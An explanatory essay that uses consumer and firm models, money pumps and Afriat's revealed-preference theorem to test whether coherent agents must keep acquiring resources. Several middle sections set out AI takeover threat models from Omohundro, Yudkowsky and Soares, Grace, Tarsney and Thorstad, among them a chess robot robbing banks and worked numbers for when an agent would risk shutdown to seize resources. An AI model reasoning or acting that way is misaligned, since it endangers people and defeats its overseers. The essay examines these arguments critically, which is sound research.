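# Rational consumers and profit-maximizing firms as tests of whether coherence implies expansion

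## The question and the two economic models

Microeconomics has two standard model agents, the rational consumer and the profit-maximizing firm. The consumer buys the combination of goods she likes best among those she can afford. The firm buys labour and materials, turns them into something to sell, and produces the amount that earns the most profit. Economists assume that both are consistent, meaning that each agent's choices all follow a single ranking of outcomes. The firm still commonly settles on a size rather than growing without limit, and the consumer, under some assumptions about her tastes, reaches a point where more goods would not make her better off.

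An argument about advanced AI also involves a consistent agent, which is usually expected to keep expanding. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 talk in Memphis, Omohundro (2009) claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on the same few drives. The reasoning goes roughly as follows. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and get nothing back, and other agents have an incentive to cause such losses. A capable agent will therefore remove its inconsistencies. It will then behave as if it were maximizing something. More resources would help it do so, whatever it is maximizing, so it will want ever more of them.

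Writers on AI call an agent coherent when its preferences are consistent enough to count as maximizing one quantity. According to the argument tested here, a coherent agent will expand, meaning that it will acquire more resources whenever the terms are acceptable, however much it already has. The argument's last step, from coherence to expansion, is disputed.

How much the consumer and the firm can settle depends on how strong a link one claims between coherence and expansion. If coherence strictly implied expansion, a single coherent agent that wanted no more resources would refute the claim. Omohundro made a weaker claim, that AI systems will want space, time, free energy and matter because more of these helps with "almost all goals". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument on his website, is also hedged. In it, more resources "usually" make better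 outcomes possible, and a drive is a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. One counterexample cannot refute a claim about most goals, so testing it requires asking how common the exceptions are and what produces them.

### Money pumps and utility functions

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a cent to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one cent, and the agent accepts. The agent then accepts B for C and a cent, and A for B and a cent. It now has the A it began with and three cents less, and the trader can start again.

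Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) defends this kind of reasoning at book length in *Money-Pump Arguments* and traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In his retelling, a dean charges a job candidate $20 for each move among three contracts. After one full circle, the candidate has paid $60 and is back to his original offer.

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of numbers fits its preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A. If it instead prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit. A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that matches an agent's preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* stresses that utility is not a substance that the agent collects. Doubling every number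 would leave every choice the same. "Maximizing utility" means only that the agent chooses the available option with the highest number.

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares expected utilities, calculated by multiplying the utility of each result by its probability and adding. In the essay's example, an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. The agent can swap an apple for a coin flip that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The coin flip has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple's 1, so the agent should swap.

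Gustafsson lists four conditions that together guarantee that an agent ranks gambles by expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
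- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

He thinks that money pumps can establish the first three. For continuity he finds only something close to one.

A known weakness of the simple pump is that an agent with foresight escapes it. The agent sees that if it ever held B it would pay to get back to A, so it takes C and refuses the next trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* fixes this by changing the order of the offers. The agent starts with A, and the trader first offers to let it keep A for a cent and end the trading. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses again, C. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C over A, so at the middle offer it is really choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between B and A less a cent, and it pays the cent.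 It could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

The money pump argument assumes that the agent wants the cent. Gustafsson says in a footnote that someone who does not prefer having more money does nothing irrational in giving it away. Yudkowsky's essay has a similar condition. In it, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange, makes three trades, and finishes with five apples and an orange. She has done badly only if apples have some positive value to her. This matters for the step from coherence to expansion because the argument assumes a desire for more, though only a cent's worth at each trade. It does not settle whether the agent would still care about cents after its first billion dollars.

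### Doubts about the earlier steps

Critics have also attacked the inference from "cannot be exploited" to "maximizes something". Some question completeness, because an agent might have no preference between two options without being indifferent. For example, a person may be unable to rank two careers even after one of them comes with a slightly higher salary. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that Gustafsson uses completeness to derive the other conditions, and it cites a decision rule by Petersen (2023) that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. If Petersen is right, an agent can be safe from exploitation without maximizing any single quantity.

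Another objection is that any behavior may count as maximizing something. Grace (2021) takes this objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah and argues against it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximizer of a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. Similarly, an airline could claim to have money-pumped a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, but perhaps she wanted a few days in Paris.

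Grace replies that an agent also has internal preferences, and that if these conflict, there is pressure to resolve the conflict even if the agent's behaviour looks excusable from outside. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a short mathematical post, instead argues that coherence has content only when one specifies what the utility is over, so the useful question is whether a system maximizes utility over something specific, such as the state of the world at the end of a process.

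Economists state in advance what each agent cares about. The consumer cares about bundles of goods and the firm cares about profit, and both are assumed to be able to rank all their options. Because both agents are coherent by construction, one can grant the early steps of the argument and examine only the last, from coherence to expansion.

### The consumer's problem and the firm's problem

Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, write the consumer's problem in one line:

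maximize u(x) subject to p · x ≤ w

Here x is a bundle, a list of how much of each good the consumer buys, and no amount can be negative. The prices are p, so the bundle costs p · x, and her wealth is w. She chooses the bundle with the highest utility among those that cost no more than w.

The problem as stated assumes very little about what the consumer wants. Her utility function u could keep rising as she gets more of everything, or it could peak. She can spend no more than her budget, but she may leave money unspent. Economists usually rule this out by separately assuming local nonsatiation, which means that close to any bundle there is another she strictly prefers. Under this assumption she spends her whole budget, but the assumption does not follow from consistency.

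The consumer cannot change prices and her wealth is fixed, so the basic problem is about spending and gives her no way to acquire more wealth. Studying acquisition requires extending the problem, for instance by letting her choose how many hours to work, so that earning more leaves her less free time.

The firm's problem, for a firm with one product, is

maximize p × q − c(q)

where q is the quantity it makes, p the price of a unit and c(q) the lowest cost of making that quantity. Suppose the price is $10 and making q units costs q² dollars. Five units bring in $50 and cost $25, for a profit of $25. A sixth unit would bring in another $10 and add $11 to the bill, so the firm makes five.

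The assumptions about wants are much stronger for the firm than for the consumer. The firm always prefers more profit, however much it already has. As with the consumer, the limits are external. In the textbook version, the firm is too small to move market prices, it takes the available technology as given, and its managers do exactly what the owners want. In the example, the firm stops at five units because each further unit costs more than the last. Whether real costs rise like that depends largely on returns to scale, meaning how output changes when a firm multiplies all its inputs by the same factor.

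So an agent with unlimited wants can stay small, and the consumer's problem also allows for a coherent agent whose wants run out. These two reasons for not expanding have different consequences for the argument about AI.

### Four meanings of "stopping"

Suppose a self-employed plumber turns down a job on Saturday. An observer sees only that she passed up money, and could explain her choice in at least four ways.

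**Her wants are satisfied.** She has all the money she has any use for, so a higher fee would not change her mind. In the consumer's problem, she is like a consumer who has bought the bundle she likes best and has money left over. A profit-maximizing firm cannot stop for this reason, because economists define it as always preferring more profit. Of the four reasons, only this one directly contradicts the step from coherence to expansion.

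An agent may stop acquiring because more would cost too much. The consumer would like the money but prefers a free Saturday to working for the fee offered. She may well take the job if the fee doubles. The firm that makes five units would likewise start growing again if its costs fell. Stopping for this reason is compatible with expansion as defined above, which means acquiring at an acceptable price, but it contradicts the prediction that a coherent agent will in fact grow without limit. How well this evidence applies to AI depends on whether AI agents would face similar costs.

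A person may turn down a job because an outside constraint prevents her from taking it. Her licence may not cover weekend work, or a court order may bar her from the building. She wants the job at the going rate and would take it if the rule went away. Regulators who block a merger constrain a firm in the same way. Fixed wealth also constrains a consumer with unlimited wants, who stops buying because her money has run out. How the consumer divides her money among goods is a matter of cost, since each purchase uses up money that could have bought something else.

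An outside limit is not evidence of contentment, and the limit may not last. Omohundro, discussing attempts to stop a system from modifying itself, argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would treat barriers as problems to solve.

She is not coherent, because last week she accepted a worse job for less money on a Saturday she valued just as much, and no ranking of money and free time fits both that decision and her refusal. Her refusal therefore shows little about what a coherent agent would do.

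The last possibility is a concern for all evidence from real people and companies, because they only approximate the models. Economists can use a theorem of Sydney Afriat's to check how closely a shopper's purchases fit some utility function, but a perfect fit is a demanding standard. Grace points out that people are persistently incoherent on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people pick a combination that doesn't maximize expected utility under any utility function. She also imagines a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside the core business the next. Its size at any moment would depend more on the conflict between those priorities than on anyone's plan.

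Greater intelligence may not make an agent fully coherent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Camara (2022) that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out fully consistent choices in a practicable amount of time, so it must settle for approximate maximization. Yudkowsky's essay concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a machine much cleverer than its observers might still look perfectly coherent to them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) treats coherence as a pressure that changes an agent only if the agent can detect its inconsistencies, has enough at stake to bother with them, is moved by the prospect of loss, and can alter its own preferences. It adds that this pressure could be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

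## The case that coherent agents keep acquiring

### From wasted resources to a drive for more

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, described machines that understand how they work well enough to improve themselves. His company was then trying to build such machines. He began with the physical point that every computation and every action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), resources he expected AI systems to want.

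He then defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, a man whose preferences among San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley are circular will keep driving around the bay, wasting time and petrol in a form of money pump. The founders of decision theory had started from axioms of rational choice, but Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey a list of axioms. He found it easier to argue that an AI that broke them would waste resources, and so would have a reason to repair itself.

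He also gave a reason to expect more consistency from self-improving machines than from animals. A male bird once took its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution removes a weakness like this only if animals meet the situation often enough for it to reduce the number of offspring they have. A self-improving machine would look for weaknesses in situations it had not yet met. If he is right, the inconsistencies of real people are poor evidence of how consistent such machines would be.

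Omohundro called rational agents "devices for converting resources into expected utility". He argued that they therefore share four subgoals, which he called drives, whether they want to make money, bring about world peace or prove theorems. They will try to use their resources more efficiently, stay in existence, acquire more resources, and find new ways of raising their utility. He offered American corporations, which have a mandate to maximize profit, as existing analogues of an agent whose only goal is acquisition.

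In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro works through his running example, a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would rather acquire resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Since most resources are in space, it would eventually want to explore space. In the abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) warns that the drive to acquire resources promotes "rapid physical expansion and imperialism".

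Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, allowed for exceptions, and in the 2007 talk he considered giving AI systems goals with built-in limits on resource use. He thought such systems would still always feel a pressure to acquire more, but his derivation doesn't support that. As he said himself, it applies to agents that can achieve their goals better with more resources, and an agent that already has everything it can use gains nothing by acquiring more. The chess robot keeps acquiring because its goal is to win as many games as possible. A robot that wanted to win only one game might stop once it had a good opening book. The argument needs a further reason to think that modest goals also lead to unlimited acquisition.

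### One want that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer three such reasons on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On one page, they answer "Probably not" to the question "Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?"

Proponents accept that some wants can be fully satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but she doesn't stockpile oxygen on dry land. The desire for wealth, the admiration of peers or a better world is harder to satisfy. Someone with both kinds of want is insatiable overall, because she still wants the rest once she has enough oxygen. An AI might be able to satisfy almost all its wants with the output of one nuclear power plant, but if a single want remained, it would prefer to spend the rest of the universe's resources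 on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them can never be fully satisfied. If each goal had a 90% chance of being satiable, independently of the others, an agent with ten goals would have about a 35% chance of being fully satiable, and an agent with fifty goals about a 0.5% chance. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the process that gave the agent one satiable goal may have made the others satiable too.

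A small example shows how much follows from one leftover want. An agent can spend its resources on two things, in amounts x and y, and its utility is

U = min(x, 10) + 0.01 × ln(1 + y)

The first term rises with x up to 10 and then stays constant, so this want can be fully satisfied. The second term contains a natural logarithm, which rises forever but more and more slowly. Each unit of x or y uses one unit of resource.

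With 10 units, the agent spends everything on x and has a utility of 10. With 1,000 units, it still spends only 10 on x, since an eleventh would add nothing, and spends the other 990 on y. The natural logarithm of 991 is about 6.9, so its utility rises to about 10.07. The agent now spends 99% of its resources on y, which supplies less than 1% of its utility. Someone watching this spending would conclude that the agent cared about almost nothing but y.

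The strongest part of the case for expansion is that an agent that hardly cares about y would still put most of its resources into y if it had enough of them. Once it has satisfied its other want, which is satiable, it puts everything left into y. With a million units, it would use 10 to satisfy the first want and put the other 999,990 into y.

### How much would it risk?

In the example so far, the agent could get the extra resources without giving up or risking anything. Suppose instead that it has 10 safe units and can gamble them for 1,000. If the attempt fails, perhaps because people notice it and shut the agent down, the agent ends up with no resources and a utility of 0. If p is the chance of failure, the gamble has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 10.069, and keeping the 10 units has a utility of 10. The agent gambles only if p is below 0.069 / 10.069, or about 0.7%.

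A larger prize makes it bolder, but slowly:

| Resources if the attempt succeeds | Utility if it succeeds | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.07 | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 10.14 | 1.4% |
| 1 trillion | 10.28 | 2.7% |
| 10^80 | 11.84 | 15.6% |

The last prize is roughly as many units as there are atoms in the observable universe. The agent would accept a coin flip between everything and nothing only if the prize were a 435-digit number of units.

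This agent is expansive, but it would refuse nearly any dangerous scheme because it accepts only small risks to gain more. An insatiable want makes an agent accept some risk, and the strength of that want determines how much. If the weight on the second term were 1 instead of 0.01, the agent would gamble for the 1,000 units at any chance of failure up to 41%.

How much the agent loses by failing matters as much. If the original agent would lose only one of its 10 units in a failed attempt, it would accept a 6.5% chance of failure. If it would lose nothing, it would make the attempt with any chance of success.

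In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proves a general version of the first half of this result. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes with a wider range of probabilities. If a new position widens that range in every direction, any agent that maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk to reach it. The proof doesn't specify how small, because that depends on the agent's utilities.

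### Goals that are never certain

Yudkowsky and Soares's second reason applies even to an agent with one simple, satiable want. They imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. Even after painting it, the superintelligence can't be perfectly sure that the car is red, so it would prefer to spend more resources on becoming slightly more certain.

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if the car is red and 0 otherwise, and that with R units of resources its chance of failure is 0.1 × 2^(−R). It fails 10% of the time with no resources and about one time in ten million with twenty units. Each unit halves the chance of failure but never brings it to zero, so the agent always prefers to take another unit if it is free. A ceiling on an agent's utility therefore does not by itself stop it from preferring more resources.

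The gains soon become very small, however. If each unit cost the agent a millionth of what the red car is worth to it, it would buy 16 units and stop. If units became a thousand times cheaper, it would buy 26. These numbers depend heavily on how fast extra resources remove doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify that rate and mention only "tiny increments of confidence". If the chance of failure were 0.1 / (1 + R), which falls much more slowly, the same cut in price would raise the agent's purchases from 315 units to 9,999.

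Uncertainty also makes an agent cautious about how it gets more resources. With ten units, the car agent fails about one time in ten thousand. If a scheme to seize more had a greater chance than that of leaving the agent destroyed and the car blue, it would make the agent less likely to achieve its goal, and the agent would do better to check the paint again.

### Goals that never end

A third kind of agent wants something to last for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it would gather matter and build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. The car agent is also of this kind if it wants no one ever to paint the car blue.

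Small yearly risks add up over long periods. A person can ignore a danger with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them in any year. An agent that faces the same danger for a million years has only about a 37% chance of surviving, and after ten million years the chance is about 0.005%. To be 99% sure of lasting a million years, the agent must reduce the yearly risk to below one in a hundred million. To have any chance of lasting forever, it must keep reducing the risk.

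This agent has much more reason to gamble than the others. Suppose that it cares only whether the car is still red in a million years. If it stays put, the chance of that is 37%. If it takes over the world, the chance is 99%, but if it tries and fails, the car is lost. It should try unless the chance of failure is above about 63%. The agent with two wants and the agent that is almost sure of its red car have little reason to gamble because they are already nearly as well off as they can be. An agent with an endless goal may be doing badly by its own standards even when it seems to have everything it needs.

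Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that maximizing utility recommends drastic changes to the universe only if the agent gives far-off outcomes enough weight relative to near ones. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend that time amassing resources for better chess. At a discount of 1% a year, an outcome a thousand years away counts for about 0.00004 of what it would count for today, and aliens a million years away count for almost nothing. Grace observes that people often have goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so customers may not want AI systems with very long-term goals. She allows that training on short-term goals could produce them anyway.

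### The cost of taking everything

Grace also objects that even agents with the right kind of goals would have to give something up to take over the universe. She would like some good romance, and she thinks taking over the universe would help if it required no sacrifice. Because it would require one, she has never seriously considered it. She writes that whether taking over the universe is the best way to reach a given goal is a "quantitative empirical question", and that for human goals it almost never is. In her example, superintelligent systems are told to maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. People buy enormous amounts from Amazon and wonder if it is too much, but murdering all humans never looks like the best strategy.

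The two-want agent can illustrate her point. Suppose that each unit of resource beyond its first 10 costs it a fixed amount of utility, for the effort of getting it. It will keep acquiring until the next unit is worth less than that:

| Cost of each extra unit, in utility | Extra units the agent acquires |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | 0 |
| 0.001 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 99 |
| 0.00001 | 999 |

The same agent, with the same insatiable want, acquires nothing in one row of the table and 999 units in another, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing the cost as well as the goal. Omohundro's conclusion that systems will want more resources is compatible with every row.

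### How far an agent would go

Grace's objection would disappear if resources became free, but another would remain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012 by developing Omohundro's idea. Bostrom argued that some things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

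Thorstad thinks this conflates claims that need separate arguments. Goal Realization is the claim that power is useful to many agents, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that those agents would pursue it. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe need a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

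His example is money, which would help him with many of his goals. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because they expect to fail and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

An agent with such scruples can be coherent. Suppose the two-want agent has a third concern, a loss of 0.1 if it harms people to get its resources. This loss is only a hundredth of what its satiable want is worth, but it exceeds the 0.069 that the 990 units of y are worth. The agent therefore won't harm people to get those units, even when success is certain and takes no effort.

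Once the agent could put about 22,000 units into y, the gain would exceed 0.1 and outweigh the scruple, so the agent would do the harm. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. A scruple ten times as strong would hold until the agent could put about 3 × 10^43 units into y. If no amount of y could add more than 0.01, even the weaker scruple would hold however much the agent could put into y.

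The outcome therefore depends on the weights a real system would end up with, and there is little evidence about those. Thorstad grants that AI systems will probably have somewhat wrong goals, but some such systems would be harmless, such as one that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. He argues that nobody has shown that training errors will become large enough to cause a catastrophe. His support for this is partly that language models grasp moral reasons well. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible grounds. That is weak evidence about weights, since a system can know what people care about and give it no weight when it acts.

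Yudkowsky and Soares would say that an AI could cause a catastrophe without an extreme appetite for power. They compare this to how people treat chimpanzees. Hardly anyone wants to exterminate chimpanzees, and many people work to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people want land and wood. An AI could treat people the same way without any interest in ruling them. Leaving people alone would take few of its resources, but it would still need some reason to do so.

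They also argue that a satiable AI could be dangerous. It might be satisfied only by a whole galaxy. It might see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. Or it might want only a few solar systems and wreck the Earth because it is the nearest place to start. In the example's terms, a want that fills up at 10 is very different from one that fills up at 10^30.

### Falling costs and falling risks

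The main reply to Grace is that her argument uses the prices humans face. A person can't take over the world, but a much more capable agent might find it easy and fairly safe. In the table of costs above, the agent acquires about ten times as much each time the price of a unit falls tenfold. Lower risk has a similar effect. The two-want agent declines 1,000 units at a 5% chance of failure but accepts them at 0.5%, though its goals have not changed. If this is right, a weaker system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would behave with better odds.

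Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from the theory. Most agents that maximize expected utility would be tempted to seek the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. The two-want agent, for example, has good prospects because its 10 units are safe. If there were a 5% chance that people would shut it down and take those units even if it didn't gamble, it would accept a 5.6% chance of failure in its gamble for 1,000, eight times the chance it accepts when the units are safe.

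Easily acquired resources would also undermine the hope that an AI will leave people alone because there is so much matter elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares 2016) models a universe divided into regions, with an agent that doesn't care what happens in one of them. The agent still has reason to act there if the resources it gains make up for the ones it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. It doesn't have to choose between that region and the others. The model leaves out the chance that an attempt fails, so it doesn't show whether the agent would risk what it already has.

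Grace agrees that taking over would probably be easier for an AI than for her, but asks how much easier. She doubts that the difficulty falls with intelligence as fast as the reply assumes. Most human power comes from pooled knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists alive, working on it. An AI would also depend on what people let it do, such as own property, hold a position or keep its wages, and its opponents would have AI tools of their own. How hard it is to take something from other people depends on how well they can defend it, so it need not get easier when everyone becomes more capable.

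Tarsney draws a similar line. He thinks the usefulness of power may predict little about what future AI agents do if their world is like the present one, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power and seeking it is risky. He thinks it predicts much more if some agent has a good chance of gaining such power.

Greater capability does not remove an agent's scruples. The agent that loses 0.1 by harming people turned down 1,000 units when they were free and certain, so being able to get the same 1,000 more easily or safely would not change its choice. But a more capable agent could also get more than 1,000 units, and this agent would stop refusing at about 22,000.

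## Why a coherent consumer can have enough

The agents that kept acquiring in the previous section always had a use for more resources, because they had a want that could never be satisfied, a doubt to reduce, or a goal with no end date. We can easily describe a consumer who runs out of uses for money, and then check whether she breaks any rule of consistency.

### A favourite bundle

Suppose she buys x apples and y loaves of bread, at $1 each, and her utility is

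u = −(x − 4)² − (y − 3)²

Her utility peaks at 0 when she has 4 apples and 3 loaves, written (4, 3), and falls as she moves away from that bundle in any direction. Economists call such a bundle a bliss point, and hers costs $7.

With $5 she can't afford (4, 3), and her best choice is (3, 2), which has a utility of −2. She could also spend $5 on (4, 1) or (2, 3), but each has a utility of −4. With $7 she buys (4, 3). With $20 she still buys (4, 3) and leaves $13 unspent, because a fifth apple would lower her utility from 0 to −1. Even if she could throw the fifth apple away, she wouldn't gain by buying it, because her utility would stay at 0.

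Her preferences are complete because the formula gives every bundle a number, and any two numbers can be compared. They are transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive. For example, (4, 3) scores 0, (5, 3) scores −1 and (4, 5) scores −4, so she prefers (4, 3) to (5, 3), (5, 3) to (4, 5), and (4, 3) to (4, 5). If she ranks gambles by expected utility, she also satisfies independence and continuity, the other two conditions on Gustafsson's list. None of the four conditions is about quantities, so none requires her to prefer ten apples to four.

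She is also very cautious about gambling. The agent with two wants in the previous section would accept a 0.7% chance of losing everything to get from 10 units to 1,000. With $7, this consumer refuses any gamble that might leave her with less, no matter how large the prize or how small the risk, because her utility is already at its maximum of 0.

Coherence therefore does not strictly imply expansion. The example does not refute Omohundro's weaker claim about almost all goals, but anyone who defends that claim has to explain why goals like hers would be rare. The four conditions do not explain this.

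### Testing purchases for consistency

Economists who study real shoppers have records of prices and purchases, not utility functions. Suppose that one week apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves for $10, when 4 apples and 2 loaves would have cost $8. The next week the prices swap, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for $10, when 2 apples and 4 loaves would have cost $8. If she had bought each basket in the other week, she would have had the same food for $4 less.

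When a shopper buys one basket and another would have cost no more, economists say she has revealed a preference for the one she bought. If the other would have cost less, the revealed preference is strict. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict one. This shopper violates GARP because her purchases reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other.

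GARP is an exact test for maximizing, thanks to a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set it out with a proof. Take any finite record of prices and purchases. According to the theorem, the following statements are either all true or all false:

- The record satisfies GARP.
- Some locally nonsatiated ranking of bundles fits the record, meaning that each purchase ranks at least as high as everything that cost no more.
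- Some continuous, concave utility function that always rises with more goods fits the record.

(A concave function is one whose gains shrink, or at least don't grow, as the amounts increase.) Economists can therefore test whether a shopper maximizes anything without guessing a formula for her utility. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to do this and how to recover her preferences from the same data.

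A yes-or-no test can fail people for small mistakes. Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, measures the size of the failure. To compute it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion and count a basket as passed over only if it would have fitted within the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper above had $10 each week and passed over a basket costing $8, so her CCEI is 0.8. A shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1.

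Economists disagree about what a score of 0.8 means. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, give the usual reading, that the shopper wastes up to 20% of each budget through inconsistent choices. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, calls it questionable to read the index as wasted income. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index by treating the shopper as trying to reach a level of utility as cheaply as possible but spending somewhat more than necessary.

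As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, a score of 1 doesn't quite guarantee consistency either. Suppose a shopper buys (2, 4) when (4, 2) costs the same, and later buys (4, 2) when (2, 4) is cheaper. She violates GARP. But if the budgets shrink by any amount at all, (4, 2) no longer fits within the first budget and the contradiction disappears, so she still scores 1.

### Where the desire for more comes in

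The second statement in Afriat's theorem includes local nonsatiation, the assumption that some nearby bundle is always better. Without it, no record of purchases could fail the test, because, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function fits every possible record. It fits even the shopper who paid $10 for each basket when she could have had it for $8. If every basket gives her a utility of 0, each week's purchase was as good as anything else she could afford.

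The same point appears in the arithmetic of the theorem. Afriat's method gives each purchase two numbers, a utility u and a number λ (lambda) that works like the value of one more dollar at that purchase. The numbers must satisfy, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (what s would have cost at t's prices − what t cost)

For the consumer with the bliss point, let t be her $7 purchase, with a utility of 0, and s her $5 purchase, with a utility of −2. The condition becomes −2 ≤ 0 + λ × (5 − 7), so λ can be any positive number up to 1, even 0.000001. Her true λ is 0, because an eighth dollar is worth nothing to her, but the theorem requires every λ to be above zero. Without that requirement, the constant utility function, with every λ set to 0, would satisfy the condition for any record.

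The consumer with the bliss point also passes the GARP test, at any prices and over any number of purchases, as long as the record lists only what she spent. When she can afford (4, 3), she buys it, and she likes nothing else as much. When she can't, she spends everything she has, because any cheaper bundle could be improved by a small change she could still afford. Either way, she strictly prefers what she bought to anything cheaper, so her revealed preferences can't form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

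By Afriat's theorem, her purchases then also fit some utility function that always rises with more goods. Someone who saw only her receipts could correctly say that she buys like a person who always wants more. It would be wrong to conclude that she does always want more, and collecting more receipts would not correct the mistake. Dziewulski and colleagues cite Philip Reny's 2015 result that GARP guarantees an increasing utility function even when the number of purchases is infinite.

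So the test gets its content from assuming that the consumer wants more, and passing it is not evidence for that assumption. Andrews, who proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models, notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices and that coherence does not restrict which objective lies behind them.

Other assumptions could serve the same purpose. One could assume that each purchase was the shopper's only favourite among the things she could afford, which rules out constant utility because a constant function makes everything a favourite. The consumer with the bliss point would pass that test even if the record included her whole income. Economists have also extended Afriat's approach, and Dziewulski and colleagues describe a theorem in which almost any ordering can replace "more goods", such as getting money earlier rather than later. For this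 consumer the ordering could be "nearer to 4 apples and 3 loaves". A consistency test needs some assumption about what counts as an improvement for the agent, but that assumption need not be about the quantity of resources.

### Money that the record leaves out

Most GARP tests would miss the unspent $13 for the simpler reason that researchers usually record what a shopper bought and at what prices, and take her budget to be whatever she spent. Andrews defines income this way. The assumption of local nonsatiation justifies this by ruling out unspent money. As *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (2015) explains, a consumer who can always find something slightly better spends her entire budget.

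Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revealed Price Preference* that a shopper could inherit a fortune partway through the records without affecting the test, because GARP compares each basket she chose only with others she could have bought for the amount she spent. They count this as a strength because the test doesn't depend on events elsewhere in her life. It also means that a consumer with $20 and one with $20 million leave the same record if both buy only (4, 3).

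Suppose a researcher records her budget as $20. She bought (4, 3) for $7, and GARP treats any bundle that costs less than her budget as one she strictly rejected, including (4, 3) itself. This implies that she strictly prefers (4, 3) to itself, which violates GARP. To remove the violation, the researcher has to shrink the budget to $7, so her CCEI is 7/20, or 0.35. The other 65% is the $13 she didn't spend. The usual reading is that she wasted up to 65% of her budget through inconsistent choices, although she made none.

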